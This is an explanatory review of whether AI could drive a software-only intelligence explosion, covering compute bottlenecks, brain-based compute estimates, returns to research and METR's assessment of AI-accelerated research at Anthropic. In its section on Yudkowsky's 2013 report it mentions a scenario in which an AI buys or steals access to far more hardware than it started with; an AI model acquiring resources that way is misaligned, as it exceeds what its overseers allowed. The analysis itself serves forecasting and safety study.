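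Small experiments can mislead, as they did on how to balance model size and data. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI extrapolated from small models and recommended that companies spend most of any additional compute on larger models. In 2022, DeepMind's Chinchilla study found that companies should increase model size and data equally. The two recipes perform almost equally well at the scales Kaplan's group tested, but their performance diverges at larger scales. Later researchers traced the mistake partly to the small size of the models, but also to not counting some of the parameters and to an unsuitable training schedule. More careful researchers could have avoided the last two errors without more chips.

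Davidson points out that software progress didn't slow down as near-frontier experiments became rarer. Josephson replies that the small experiments at leading companies have grown too. A test on dozens or hundreds of H100s is small next to a frontier training run, but it uses far more compute than almost anyone had a few years ago. If so, the record shows that companies can make progress using medium-sized experiments, but not that they could keep finding important methods if those experiments stopped growing.

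Tillman adds that more compute makes scale-dependent methods easier to recognise. If nobody had discovered the transformer, even a badly built one would beat an LSTM by a wide margin with today's compute, so noticing it would take little judgement. On a fixed stock of chips, researchers would have to recognise such methods while their advantage was still small. Superhuman researchers would have better judgement, which could make up for some of the missing compute, but how much is unknown.

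### Separating the causes of past progress

Companies have improved their algorithms, training data and compute at the same time, so it is hard to tell from historical trends what better algorithms would have achieved alone. Ho gives the example of GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, a much stronger model released almost six years later. At his best guess of tenfold software progress a year, DeepSeek-V3 should be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2. Its design differs from GPT-2's, but not in ways that could obviously explain a factor of a million. He suspects that better data and larger training runs explain much of the difference.

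The problem remains even when estimates agree. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares three sources that estimate compute requirements halve every six to eight months, and argues that they measure different things. Two of the figures are for training, while the third is for running finished models and mostly reflects small models learning from large ones.

Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill have therefore proposed controlled experiments to replace some of the argument from historical trends. They describe the experiments briefly, and the last two columns of the table go beyond their account of how the results might be interpreted.

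| Experiment | Result that would favour software alone | Result that would favour more hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Assign compute budgets to researchers at random and compare what they discover | Researchers with little compute discover almost as much as those with a lot | Discoveries fall nearly in proportion to compute |
| Test the same methods at many training scales | Results on small models predict which methods are best on large ones | The best methods for large models look ordinary or harmful on small ones |
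| Vary algorithms and training data separately | Most gains come from algorithms, or from data that AI could improve by itself | Most gains come from data that AI could not produce without people or more compute |

The trial with random budgets would be the most direct test of whether thinking can replace experiments, but it would need a wide range of budgets. Halving everyone's compute would mainly show how much compute matters at present. To estimate σ, researchers would have to check whether each further cut hurts more than the last, as it would if thinking were a poor substitute. They would also need to retest the discoveries on larger models. Otherwise the trial might reward people for improvements that work only on small ones.

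No published trial appears to have assigned compute budgets in this way. METR (2026), an organisation that measures AI capabilities, has done related work using a public contest to speed up the training of a small language model. It aims to compare the progress that people and AI agents make for the same total cost, including labour, experiments and running the AI. Each further 1% improvement costs very roughly $2,500 when people do the work. After preliminary runs costing more than $10,000, METR estimated that people become more cost-effective than AI agents once the budget passes a threshold somewhere between zero and $3,000. This doesn't show how far thinking can replace experiments, but the same method could if METR also varied the share of each budget spent on compute.

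The data experiment does have a close counterpart in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026). Patel and Han took one published training recipe and one public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025. They trained small models with combinations of recipe and text, then tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10^19 operations, which an H100 at full speed can do in about three hours, training was 12 times as efficient with the newest data as with the oldest, and 3.7 times as efficient with the newest recipe as with the oldest.

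Multiplying the two gains would give about a 44-fold improvement in efficiency over the six years, but the newest recipe and data together gave only about 15-fold, or 1.57 times a year. So the gains overlap, much as Gundlach and colleagues found for improvements to the transformer.

Patel and Han warn that data quality may matter less for large models, which have room to learn from almost anything, and that strict filtering can hurt these models by leaving too little text. They also think efficiency at a fixed scale is the wrong measure of much research on model design, because that research mainly made much larger training runs possible. Their experiment is therefore better evidence about small models than about frontier models, and it does not cover synthetic data or reinforcement learning.

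Only a few companies have enough compute to run tests at frontier scale, and they may already have much of the evidence. Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026), a podcast conversation between Tillman and Davidson from November, covers the case for making that evidence public.

### What would continue on fixed chips

Tillman used the earlier version of the study by Gundlach and colleagues to estimate how fast software would have improved without growth in compute. In that version, the estimated total efficiency gain was 21,400-fold when training runs grew as they did historically. With every run held at 10^18 operations, the gain fell to 155-fold, and efficiency took about 13 months to double instead of about 7. Nearly all of the 155-fold gain came from the switch to the transformer.

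That comparison doesn't quite fit a software-only explosion. A company with a fixed number of chips would still have a great many, so it would benefit immediately from a new method that works best at large scale. But the advantage of methods it already used would stop growing, and it could no longer discover methods that work only at scales it had never reached.

By the revised figures, a company that had already adopted the transformer in 2017 and then trained at the 2023 scale throughout would have gained a factor of 3.7 by 2023 from a better balance of model size and data, and a factor of 2.6 from the other improvements. Together these make a nearly tenfold gain in six years, or about 1.5 times a year, compared with the usual estimate of 3 times a year. Patel and Han's figure for small models, 1.57 times a year, is close to the 1.5 figure, but partly by coincidence, since theirs includes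 better data and the 1.5 figure does not.

If software improved 1.57 times a year without growth in training runs and 3 times a year with it, it would double about 40% as often on fixed chips as it does when training runs grow. Davidson and Houlden assumed about 56% when they adjusted r for the loss of growth in training compute. Using 40% would lower their central estimate of r from 1.2 to about 0.9, just below the point where progress accelerates.

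The effect on the first year could be larger. Davidson and Houlden's simulation starts with software improving about eight times as fast as in 2020–2024. If growing training runs produced 60% of the software progress in those years, research would have to become about 20 times as productive to reach that speed on fixed chips. If research became only eight times as productive, software would improve about three times as fast as in 2020–2024, and fitting three years of AI progress into one requires about six times that pace. This matters less if their cautious choice of starting speed already allows for some of the slowdown.

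Progress on fixed chips could be faster than these figures suggest, for several reasons. The figures leave out gains from post-training. Ho notes that AI capabilities improved in the year before he wrote even though training compute grew little, which is probably easier to explain by better data than by scale. Researchers in those years were also often trying to make larger training runs work. Without new chips, they would put that effort into getting more from the chips they had. DeepSeek did this when export controls limited its access to advanced chips. It trained DeepSeek-V3 in 2.8 million chip-hours, while Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model took 31 million on more powerful chips. But according to Josephson, DeepSeek's most important methods work best at large scale, so this is evidence of what a company can do with a limited stock of chips, not of what it could discover with small experiments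 alone.

If better data drove most past progress, further progress depends on where the next improvements in data would come from. Patel and Han mostly compared ways of selecting text from the same copies of the public web, and selecting from a fixed supply can only improve the data so much. A commenter on Ho's article at Epoch AI expects companies to have spent tens of billions of dollars on training environments by the time AI automates research, which would leave fewer easy gains. But the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt has pointed out that much of the work of improving data is trying different selections and seeing which one trains the better model. Automated researchers could do that quickly, though each trial uses compute.

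Tillman doesn't think scale dependence rules out a software-only explosion. If each new level of compute makes new methods available, past progress on fixed compute is a poor guide to what researchers would find at a much higher level. For example, an explosion that began when companies could train with 10^32 operations might use many methods that are useless at 10^27. However, there is no direct evidence that larger scales offer more discoveries than smaller ones did. If they do, the amount of hardware in place when AI takes over research would matter even if nobody added a chip afterwards. AGI that arrived later, after more hardware had been built, could then be followed by a faster software explosion.

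## How much computing power a superhuman system would need

A company that uses AI systems as researchers has to divide its chips between those systems and their experiments. How many of these systems it can run depends on how much compute a human-level system needs, and estimates of that differ enormously. Some writers think one gaming graphics card would be enough, while others think the first human-level systems could need so much compute that even a very large data centre could run only a few.

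### The brain as proof of what is possible

Yudkowsky (2013) made an early case for modest hardware in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, a report for MIRI. He argued that an AI could make large gains by using its existing computing power better, or by renting more at short notice, without waiting for new chip factories. An AI that can reinvest its gains would choose whatever produces further gains fastest. He points out that an investment that returns 100-fold in a year is far worse than one that returns 1.001-fold in an hour. Reinvested every hour, the second would grow more than 6,000-fold in a year. Better code can produce gains within hours, much sooner than a new chip factory could, so the AI would keep improving its code for as long as that worked.

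Yudkowsky also argues that human evolution counts against the idea that each step up in intelligence needs exponentially more hardware. The path from *Australopithecus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take a hundredfold increase in brain size. Human brains are about four times the size of chimpanzee brains, but he attributes most of the difference in ability to better algorithms, since evolution can change the size of an organ quite easily. He also sees plenty of room for intelligence above the human level, because the brain has about 10^14 processing elements, yet most people can't multiply two three-digit numbers in their heads.

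Part of Yudkowsky's argument suggests that more hardware would help. The brain uses about 20% of the body's energy, so it would probably have shrunk if better algorithms had made extra neurons less useful. It grew instead, and Yudkowsky concludes that better algorithms made extra brain tissue more useful. By the same reasoning, a better AI algorithm could make each extra chip more useful. In his scenario, the AI also buys or steals access to far more hardware than it started with. That was easier to imagine for a small project in 2013 than for a company that already has more than a million AI chips and would struggle to find a hundred times as many.

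In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes expects even lower requirements. He thinks language models will never become superintelligent, but that a different kind of algorithm, closer to the brain's, eventually will. He guesses that a human-level system working at human speed would need roughly one consumer gaming graphics card, even for training from scratch.

His evidence is the human cortex, which he describes as a more or less uniform learning algorithm made of about 100 million repeating units. The design has to be simple enough to fit in the genome, and evolution had little time to change it after humans and chimpanzees separated. Yet the same design enabled humans to learn to farm, do science and build rockets. Nobody knows how the cortex works, so at least one very powerful learning algorithm is still undiscovered.

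If Byrnes is right, the world already has a huge compute overhang, meaning enough chips to use a software advance on a large scale immediately. He expects that existing chips could run hundreds of millions of human-level systems. He also guesses that getting from the first impressive results to superintelligence would take only 0 to 30 person-years of research. The transition would then need neither new hardware nor self-improving AI.

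Byrnes's claim about training is hard to reconcile with other estimates. Davidson and Houlden's Forethought paper puts human lifetime learning at about 10^24 operations, the number a brain would perform in 30 years at 10^15 a second. A gaming card that performs about 10^14 a second would need roughly 300 years. Byrnes can be right only if the brain computes much less than this or the new algorithm learns with much less computation than the brain. He says his guess rests on his views about which computations the brain performs, and he defends it elsewhere.

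The brain shows that human-level intelligence is possible on modest hardware, but researchers may not find an equally efficient algorithm first. Evolution built the brain through changes that were mostly useful one at a time, which suggests that weaker versions of the algorithm also work. If an early version needed 1,000 times as much compute as the brain, companies could still run it on the large clusters they already have. AI could then reach human level with inefficient software, years before it could run on a gaming card.

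Byrnes expects incomplete versions of the new algorithm to do nothing impressive, so he thinks it will be nearly finished by the time anyone notices it. He concedes that sudden breakthroughs are rare in technologies with so much profit at stake, though he cites wheeled suitcases and Bitcoin as inventions that could have come much earlier. His view also depends on language models stalling before they can automate research. Since he wrote, these models have taken on a growing share of the work at AI companies, which makes it more likely that the first automated researchers will be large models that need a lot of compute.

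### How many AI researchers a cluster can run

The brain is also a common basis for estimating how much computing power a human-level system needs to run. Joe Carlsmith's central estimate in 2020 was that matching the brain takes about 10^15 operations a second, roughly the top speed of one H100.

Suppose a company has 200,000 such chips, as many as the first Colossus had in early 2025, and gets 40% of their top speed in practice. Together they perform

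200,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 8 × 10^19 operations a second.

| Operations a second per AI researcher | AI researchers the cluster can run | Chips per AI researcher |
|---|---|---|
| 10^14 | 800,000 | 0.25 |
| 10^15 (Carlsmith's estimate for the brain) | 80,000 | 2.5 |
| 10^16 | 8,000 | 25 |
| 10^17 | 800 | 250 |
| 10^18 | 80 | 2,500 |

Toby Ord, an Oxford researcher, argues that if the first human-level systems need a lot of inference compute, few copies can run until more chips exist. This could easily happen, because companies already get better results by letting models reason for longer or make many attempts at a problem. If a model runs on 10^15 operations a second but needs 1,000 parallel attempts to match a good researcher, it would use 10^18 operations a second in total.

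In that case, AI that could do all AI research might at first make little difference. A company with 2,000 human researchers would add only 4% to its staff by running 80 AI ones, and might get more from using those chips for experiments. It would still need its human researchers. The wait for more chips is part of the gap between automated AI research and superintelligence if that gap starts with the first system able to do the work, but most of the wait comes before the gap if it starts when the company no longer needs its human staff.

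Chan and colleagues' estimate of 20 million AI researchers at OpenAI assumes that each one needs very little computing power. If half of the company's 1.74 million H100s ran them at 40% of top speed, each researcher would get less than 2 × 10^13 operations a second, about a fiftieth of Carlsmith's figure for the brain. If each researcher needed 10^18 operations a second, the same chips would run about 350.

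Davidson and Houlden's simulation also starts with a large workforce. It gives a company AI labour equal to 900 times its human staff, so a company with 2,000 researchers would have the equivalent of 1.8 million AI researchers. Running them at 10^15 operations a second each would take 4.5 million H100 chips working at 40% of top speed, more than twice OpenAI's stock at the end of 2025. A leading company might have that many chips by the time AI takes over research. But if human-level systems at first need much more computing power than the brain, the company would reach the simulation's starting point some time after building the first system able to do the work.

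### How fast running costs fall

The number of researchers also grows as software gets cheaper to run. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Karthik Tadepalli of GovAI relies mainly on *The Price of Progress*, a study by Gundlach and colleagues. Using the prices of open models, which anyone can download and run, between April 2024 and November 2025, the study found that the cost of reaching a fixed score on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, fell by a factor of 3.22 a year after allowing for cheaper hardware. The 90% interval is 1.54 to 6.75, and the rate depends strongly on the score chosen.

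Prices have fallen much faster. An Epoch AI study that Tadepalli cites found that they fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the test and the score. But part of this decline came from better chips and changes in pricing, which wouldn't help a company with a fixed stock of chips. Another part came from using more compute in training to make a model cheaper to run. According to another Epoch AI estimate, cutting inference compute tenfold takes 10 to 100 times as much training compute. A company could do this with the chips it has, but it would have less compute left for experiments and for training the next model.

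The next table assumes the company starts with 80 AI researchers, each using 10^18 operations a second. It shows how many years the company would take to reach 2,000 AI researchers, enough to match its human staff, or 80,000, the number it could run if each needed only as much compute as the brain. The columns for growing chips assume 3.3-fold growth a year, the recent worldwide rate.

| Yearly fall in running cost | 2,000 researchers, fixed chips | 2,000 researchers, growing chips | 80,000 researchers, fixed chips | 80,000 researchers, growing chips |
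|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.54-fold | 7.5 years | 2.0 years | 16 years | 4.2 years |
| 3.22-fold | 2.8 years | 1.4 years | 5.9 years | 2.9 years |
| 6.75-fold | 1.7 years | 1.0 years | 3.6 years | 2.2 years |

At the middle rate, the hardware buildout halves the wait. AI researchers could shorten it by speeding up the research that lowers costs, but a few hundred of them wouldn't have much effect. So if human-level AI is very expensive at first, new hardware matters most at the beginning, before the software feedback loop has enough researchers to accelerate.

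These rates may be wrong for a system that does research, and there are no cost trends yet for AI that does a researcher's whole job. Small models can learn to answer science questions by copying large ones, but copying a good researcher may be harder. However, a system that needs 1,000 attempts to do what a person does in one probably wastes a lot of effort that better training could remove. Eth and Davidson expect such savings soon after automation.

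Better training methods also reduce the compute needed to run a model, though usually by less than they reduce training compute. Training compute is roughly proportional to a model's size multiplied by the amount of data. If size and data grow in proportion, as the Chinchilla study recommends, a model trained with a quarter of the compute is half the size. The compute needed to run a model is proportional to its size, so a fourfold gain in training efficiency would cut the compute needed to run a model of the same ability by about half. Davidson and Houlden take this twofold reduction as the low end and a fourfold reduction as the high end.

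This affects whether an intelligence explosion could be sustained solely by making copies that need less compute to run. For that case, Davidson and Houlden lower their starting figure for r, the returns to software research, from 1.4 to about 1. They then raise it to between 1 and 2 to account for methods that shrink a finished model or send easy tasks to a smaller one. Before adjusting for fixed hardware, their main estimate of r is about 4, so most of the feedback loop's strength comes from AI researchers becoming more capable rather than more numerous.

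### Cheaper AI labour and more capable AI labour

Counting researchers assumes that more researchers can make up for less skilled ones. Tadepalli objects that the usual formula implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. His own model therefore separates two kinds of progress. Efficiency is how much research a unit of compute produces on the tasks AI can do, and capability is the share of research tasks AI can do.

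He treats the tasks as complements, so a project that does most of them very well still moves slowly if it does the rest badly. His central value for σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, is 0.61. The table applies his formula to different amounts of AI labour and different shares of automated tasks. The results are multiples of what the human staff would achieve alone.

| Share of tasks AI can do | AI labour 10 times human labour | AI labour 1,000 times human labour | Unlimited AI labour |
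|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.3 | 5.8 | 5.9 |
| 90% | 11 | 210 | 370 |
| 99% | 11 | 960 | 130,000 |

Making AI 100 times cheaper hardly helps if it can do only half the tasks, because people still have to do the other half. Extending AI from 90% to 99% of tasks adds nothing when there is only ten times as much AI labour as human labour, because the same compute has to cover more work. A system could then be good enough to do nearly every task but too expensive to do much of any of them, which is another form of Ord's problem.

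An explosion in this model therefore requires both kinds of progress to be fast enough. Tadepalli calculates a separate return for each, and both returns have to exceed 1, much like r. For efficiency, he divides growth in software efficiency by growth in research staff. His pooled estimate is that efficiency grows about 2.5-fold a year, while staff at the leading companies grow about 2.4-fold. The return is the ratio of the logarithms of these two figures, which is 1.07.

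Capability is harder to measure because nobody has published a full list of research tasks with a record of which ones AI can do. Tadepalli uses METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that AI completes with a 50% success rate. The horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and he attributes 46% of its growth to software. He then estimates how much research time people spend on tasks of each length and finds that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the remaining work that only humans could do. This gives a capability return of 3.45.

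When all the inputs vary, 49% of simulations produce an explosion. The efficiency return exceeds 1 in 56% of the simulations, the capability return exceeds 1 in 85%, and the efficiency return is the lower of the two in 80%. Tadepalli warns against reading the 49% as the probability of an explosion, because he chose the input ranges to span published evidence that is itself weak. The growth rate of efficiency affects the result most. Explosions occur in none of the simulations with the slowest fifth of growth rates and in 85% of those with the fastest fifth.

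The efficiency return also depends heavily on the inputs chosen. The pooled growth rate gives one-sixth of its weight to an estimate of past training progress that did not depend on scale, which was only about 2.6-fold between 2012 and 2023. Leaving that estimate out would raise the return from 1.07 to about 1.26. The measure of research effort matters even more. Research and engineering staff across the whole sector have grown by only about 23% a year, which would give a return above 4. Counting experiment compute as an input would lower the return to 0.8. Tadepalli's main estimate counts only staff at leading companies, but the price data come from open models, which draw on the work of a wider group.

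The 60% figure in his capability estimate comes from only 15 tasks, all of which took people more than four hours. Including tasks that took people more than one hour lowers the figure to about 30%. METR's tasks also have clear goals and automatic scoring, which much research lacks.

Tadepalli leaves out training compute and experiment compute, so a shortage of either could still prevent an explosion even if the conditions in his model are met. He also assumes that humans will always do some tasks, whereas the gap between automated AI research and superintelligence begins when AI can do them all. In that case, total research in his formula would be human labour plus AI labour, and only the efficiency condition would remain. But he counts AI that chooses better research directions than any human as merely more efficient, so his estimates leave out most of what superhuman judgement might add.

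### How far software could improve

Even a strong loop would stop once software could not improve further. Davidson and Houlden assume that limit lies 6 to 16 orders of magnitude beyond the software that first automates AI research, though they call this a massive uncertainty.

They reach the range in two steps. They roughly guess that companies will train the first fully automated researchers with 10^28 operations. Human lifetime learning takes about 10^24, so software could become 10,000 times as efficient at learning before it matched a person. Allowing for uncertainty about both numbers, they put this gain at 2 to 6 orders of magnitude.

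The second step is to estimate how far human learning is from the limit. Davidson and Houlden list seven reasons why human learning might be inefficient and guess how much AI could gain from each.

| Weakness of human learning | Possible gain |
|---|---|
| Too little experience for the size of the brain | 10 to 100,000 times |
| Much of that experience has nothing to do with the job | 3 to 10 times |
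| Poor teaching materials | 3 to 300 times |
| Physical constraints, such as slow signals between distant parts of the brain | 3 to 100 times |
| No one person has all the best genetic variants | 3 to 10 times |
| A learning algorithm that evolution found by blind search | 3 to 30 times |
| Slow communication through language | 3 to 10 times |

Multiplying the low figures gives about 4 orders of magnitude, and multiplying the high ones gives about 14. Davidson and Houlden cut the 14 to 10 because some of the gains may overlap. The first step adds another 2 to 6 orders of magnitude, for a total of 6 to 16.

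The first row contributes the most at the high end. By the Chinchilla rule, a model should have about 20 pieces of training data per parameter. If the brain's 10^14 synapses count as parameters, and a person receives one piece of data a second for 30 years, the brain gets about 10^9 pieces when it should have 2 × 10^15. A smaller brain with far more experience could then learn just as much with much less computation. A calculation based on the Chinchilla results estimated the reduction at 4.5 orders of magnitude.

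Tillman doubts this part of the estimate. In a Forethought podcast with Davidson, he discusses its implication that an ideal brain would be the size of a honeybee's and learn for a million years. The Chinchilla rule describes how transformers learn from text, and nobody has shown that it holds for brains. Counting one piece of data a second is also arbitrary. At 1,000 a second, the brain would be short of data by a factor of 2,000 instead of 2 million. Davidson and Houlden accept that the brain may follow a different rule, but think people probably die long before they have learned all their brains could hold.

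Without the first row, the remaining gains multiply to between 3 and 9 orders of magnitude, which would lower the overall range to between 5 and 15. The top of the range hardly changes because Davidson and Houlden had already reduced it. This is still more than enough for three years of AI progress from software alone, which takes three orders of magnitude. Ten years of progress takes ten, and the share of the range that allows this falls from 60% to 50%. If the remaining six rows overlap too, that share would be lower still.

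Past efficiency gains are another reason for caution. The largest gain in training efficiency that Davidson and Houlden cite is about a hundredfold over three years, for models at the level of GPT-2. Even the bottom of their range would be a gain 10,000 times as large.

Davidson and Houlden also illustrate what a gain of six orders of magnitude might produce, using an estimate by Ryan Greenblatt. A company that began with 30,000 AI researchers at the level of top experts, each thinking at 30 times human speed, could end up with 30 million thinking at 120 times human speed. Each would surpass the best human expert by about three times as much as that expert surpasses a median one. This assumes that the company keeps all its chips and uses the better software to train more capable systems on them. Davidson and Houlden's range measures how much better a system could become on the same training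 compute. It offers little support for the idea that a superintelligence could run on a gaming card, because that depends on how little compute a system of a given ability could use.

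## What acceleration inside AI companies shows so far

Most of the estimates so far rest on research that people did with little help from AI, or on guesses about research that AI would do alone. AI companies now work somewhere between these two cases. At Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, AI does much of the research under human direction, so its records provide some direct evidence of how strongly AI speeds up its own improvement.

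### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is based on access to the company from 12 August to 29 October. METR's staff saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures for training compute and algorithmic efficiency, headcounts, and spending on AI agents. They also interviewed about 15 employees, according to passages the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

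The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of unofficial notes on an Anthropic system card, describes this version as covering about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. A statistical method estimates each benchmark's difficulty and each model's ability together, so Anthropic can compare models that were tested on different benchmarks. To look for acceleration, Anthropic fits two joined straight lines to the scores over time and compares their slopes.

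METR found that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). At that rate, Anthropic made about two years of progress in one.

The figure depends on which models the analysis includes. Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 gave 1.7. METR's figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models, according to Infobae's Spanish-language news report *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that three of these models finished training between July and October. Mowshowitz notes that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump, at Claude Mythos, with no lasting change in the rate of progress. Overall, METR estimates the acceleration at about twofold but would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3.

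These figures describe progress on well-specified tasks, which have clear goals and answers that are easy to check. Progress on vaguer work may have been slower. The comparison would also overstate the acceleration if Anthropic's progress before October 2025 was unusually slow, which METR thinks is possible. However, METR saw signs that some growth rates had risen further in recent months, and the index has sometimes understated how much new models change real work.

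METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, Infobae reports, though it thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025. AI contributes mainly by assisting researchers. Similarly, by Anthropic's own measure, AI at least collaborated on more than 90% of the company's AI research and development in August, including the 26% that it did largely on its own, but none of the work was fully autonomous, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*.

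In informal polls, employees with access to the best internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR treats this as very weak evidence because people answered quickly and one person's productivity gain is not the same as the company's. METR (2026) had already found in May that an earlier Anthropic survey about automated research was of little use for judging the risk, partly because the sample was small and the questions were too coarse.

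Anthropic had the right to redact the report and removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including its reasons for crediting AI with most of the acceleration, so outsiders must take the 80% figure largely on trust. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, saying the details could show competitors how to go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). METR takes no payment for its work, though AI companies give it access to their models.

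McCandlish also promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of its pace within weeks, but it does not seem to have done so by early December. In its stock market filing, the company said it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, which is roughly a doubling of its pace with AI as a plausible cause. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra says she thinks Anthropic has already met that threshold. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version.

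### How much faster the research must have become

Doubling overall progress requires more than doubling software progress, because compute also contributes. Davidson and Houlden assume that compute accounted for half of earlier progress and still contributes at its old rate. Under those assumptions, software has to supply 1.4 of METR's 1.9, up from 0.5 of the earlier 1, which makes software progress 2.8 times as fast. The ends of METR's interval give 2 and 4.6 times.

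If nothing else changed, researchers must have sped up by more than that, because they also need chips to test their ideas. Cotra gives labour and experiment compute equal weight, so the gain in labour has to be the square of the gain in software progress. She uses a range of 2 to 3 times for software, which implies 4 to 9 times for labour. She then raises her labour estimate to about 10 times, very tentatively, because faster research uses up the easier ideas sooner.

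Cotra's estimate of 10 is close to the 12 that employees report, but this agreement only weakly supports either figure. Cotra assumes that AI labour alone caused the acceleration and calculates what researchers would have needed for that, so the estimate can't also be evidence that AI was the cause. An independent estimate would have to be based on researchers' output. Anthropic says its staff merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Thomas Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own view, calculates that this means researchers' output more than doubled, if code quality hasn't changed. Some of his colleagues disagree with his conclusion.

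A gain of 10 would be enough to explain the acceleration by itself, but a gain of 2 would be far too small, so there may be another cause.

### Whether extra research compute explains part of it

METR's result concerns training compute and does not rule out faster growth in the compute that researchers use to test ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that Anthropic would have had a strong reason to expand that compute, because each chip used for testing becomes more valuable once AI lets researchers produce more ideas.

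Tadepalli uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt, in which software progress is proportional to

(labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45.

Greenblatt's weights are close to the equal weights that Davidson and Cotra use. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt explains that a fourfold gain in labour would mean the company was as happy with its AI tools as it would be with staff who had no AI but could do four hours of work in every hour. He thought it very unlikely that Mythos had achieved this. With his weights, a fourfold gain would make software progress about 2.1 times as fast (4^0.55) without any extra compute.

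But the company would want more compute, because in this formula the value of one more chip rises with the ratio of labour to compute. Quadrupling labour makes that chip 2.1 times as valuable, so if chips cost the same as before, it pays to keep adding them until compute has quadrupled too. Research then goes 4^0.55 × 4^0.45 = 4 times as fast. On a log scale, AI labour contributes 55% of the gain and compute contributes 45%.

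Applying this split to the 80% of the acceleration that METR attributes to AI gives 44% of the total to AI labour and 36% to extra compute. Other causes account for the remaining 20%. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), a language model's summary of Tadepalli's post, includes these figures, which follow from the formula.

METR's interviews offer some support for the idea that faster AI research requires more hardware. One Anthropic researcher said that ideas and compute now limit their work and code no longer does, and another said AI lets people try many more experiments at once. Running more experiments at once usually takes more chips, unless researchers also make each experiment need less compute.

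The weak point is the assumption that the price of extra compute stays the same however much the company adds. If each doubling of research compute makes further chips more expensive, the company will add fewer of them. The table shows what happens in Greenblatt's formula when AI quadruples research labour, with research compute given relative to what the company would have had without the gain in labour.

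| Cost of further compute after each doubling | Research compute | Pace of research | AI labour's share of the gain | Share if other causes explain a fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 4× | 4× | 55% | 44% |
| 1.5 times as high | 2.0× | 2.9× | 72% | 57% |
| Twice as high | 1.6× | 2.7× | 78% | 62% |
| 4 times as high | 1.3× | 2.5× | 85% | 68% |
| No extra compute available | 1× | 2.1× | 100% | 80% |

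The claim that AI's share is below half fails if each doubling raises the cost of further compute by as little as about 15%. METR's 80% figure could be right even if extra compute contributed. If the cost rises by a factor of about 2.4 with each doubling (Barlark gives 2.5), AI labour supplies 80% of the gain and extra compute supplies the rest, but only if there were no other causes.

Cost probably did rise, because memory makers had sold much of their output in advance and companies sign leases for data centres years before they use them. Anthropic could have moved chips from customers to researchers, but figures in Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* put its recent revenue growth at about tenfold a year, so those chips had become more valuable to its customers too. But frontier companies use only a minority of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI, so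 a fast-growing company has plenty of chips to bid for. A rise of between 1.2 and 2 times for each doubling seems more plausible than no rise, and would mean that AI labour accounted for a little over half of the acceleration.

The weights matter about as much. If labour's weight were 0.9, AI labour's share would be 72% even at constant cost. But companies that divide their budgets sensibly spend on each input roughly in proportion to what it contributes, and Epoch AI's estimates suggest that AI companies spend less on staff than on research compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing models. With a weight of one-third, AI labour's share would be 27% at constant cost and 53% if cost doubled each time.

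METR and Tadepalli may also mean different things by what AI caused. If Anthropic bought extra chips only because AI had made its researchers more productive, then without AI it would have had neither the extra labour nor the chips. In that sense AI caused the whole 80%, and METR could be right about what would have happened without AI. Tadepalli is asking how much of the acceleration would have remained if the company could not get more research compute, which is the relevant question for the dispute about fixed chips.

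### Whether the loop can sustain itself

An acceleration caused by AI does not have to continue. Cunningham and colleagues call it self-sustaining only if AI can keep speeding up its own progress with no further growth in human staff, compute or other outside inputs. Their condition multiplies three quantities:

- how much software efficiency improves, in the end, when research effort rises by 1% (the returns to software research, r);
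- how much research effort rises when AI becomes more capable;
- how much more capable AI becomes when software efficiency rises.

Progress sustains its own acceleration if the product is above 1. Suppose r is 1.2 and a 10% gain in software efficiency makes AI better, which raises research effort by 5%. The extra effort then improves software by about another 6%. Each gain is 0.6 times as large as the one before, so the loop fades. When AI does all the research on fixed chips, the simple version of the loop assumes that research effort rises as fast as software efficiency, so r only needs to be above 1.

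Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the condition holds if each one-point rise in the Epoch Capabilities Index makes AI research at least 15% more productive. They calculate a gain of about 9% per point since companies introduced coding agents, based on engineers' reports of how much AI helps them. That is about 60% of the gain the condition requires. They stress that both figures are rough and that the gain per point has been increasing.

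If research productivity rises 15% per index point, it doubles every five points, compared with about every eight at 9%. By Epoch AI's rule of thumb, METR's time horizon also doubles every five points. So for the acceleration to sustain itself, research productivity would have to double each time the length of tasks AI can do doubles.

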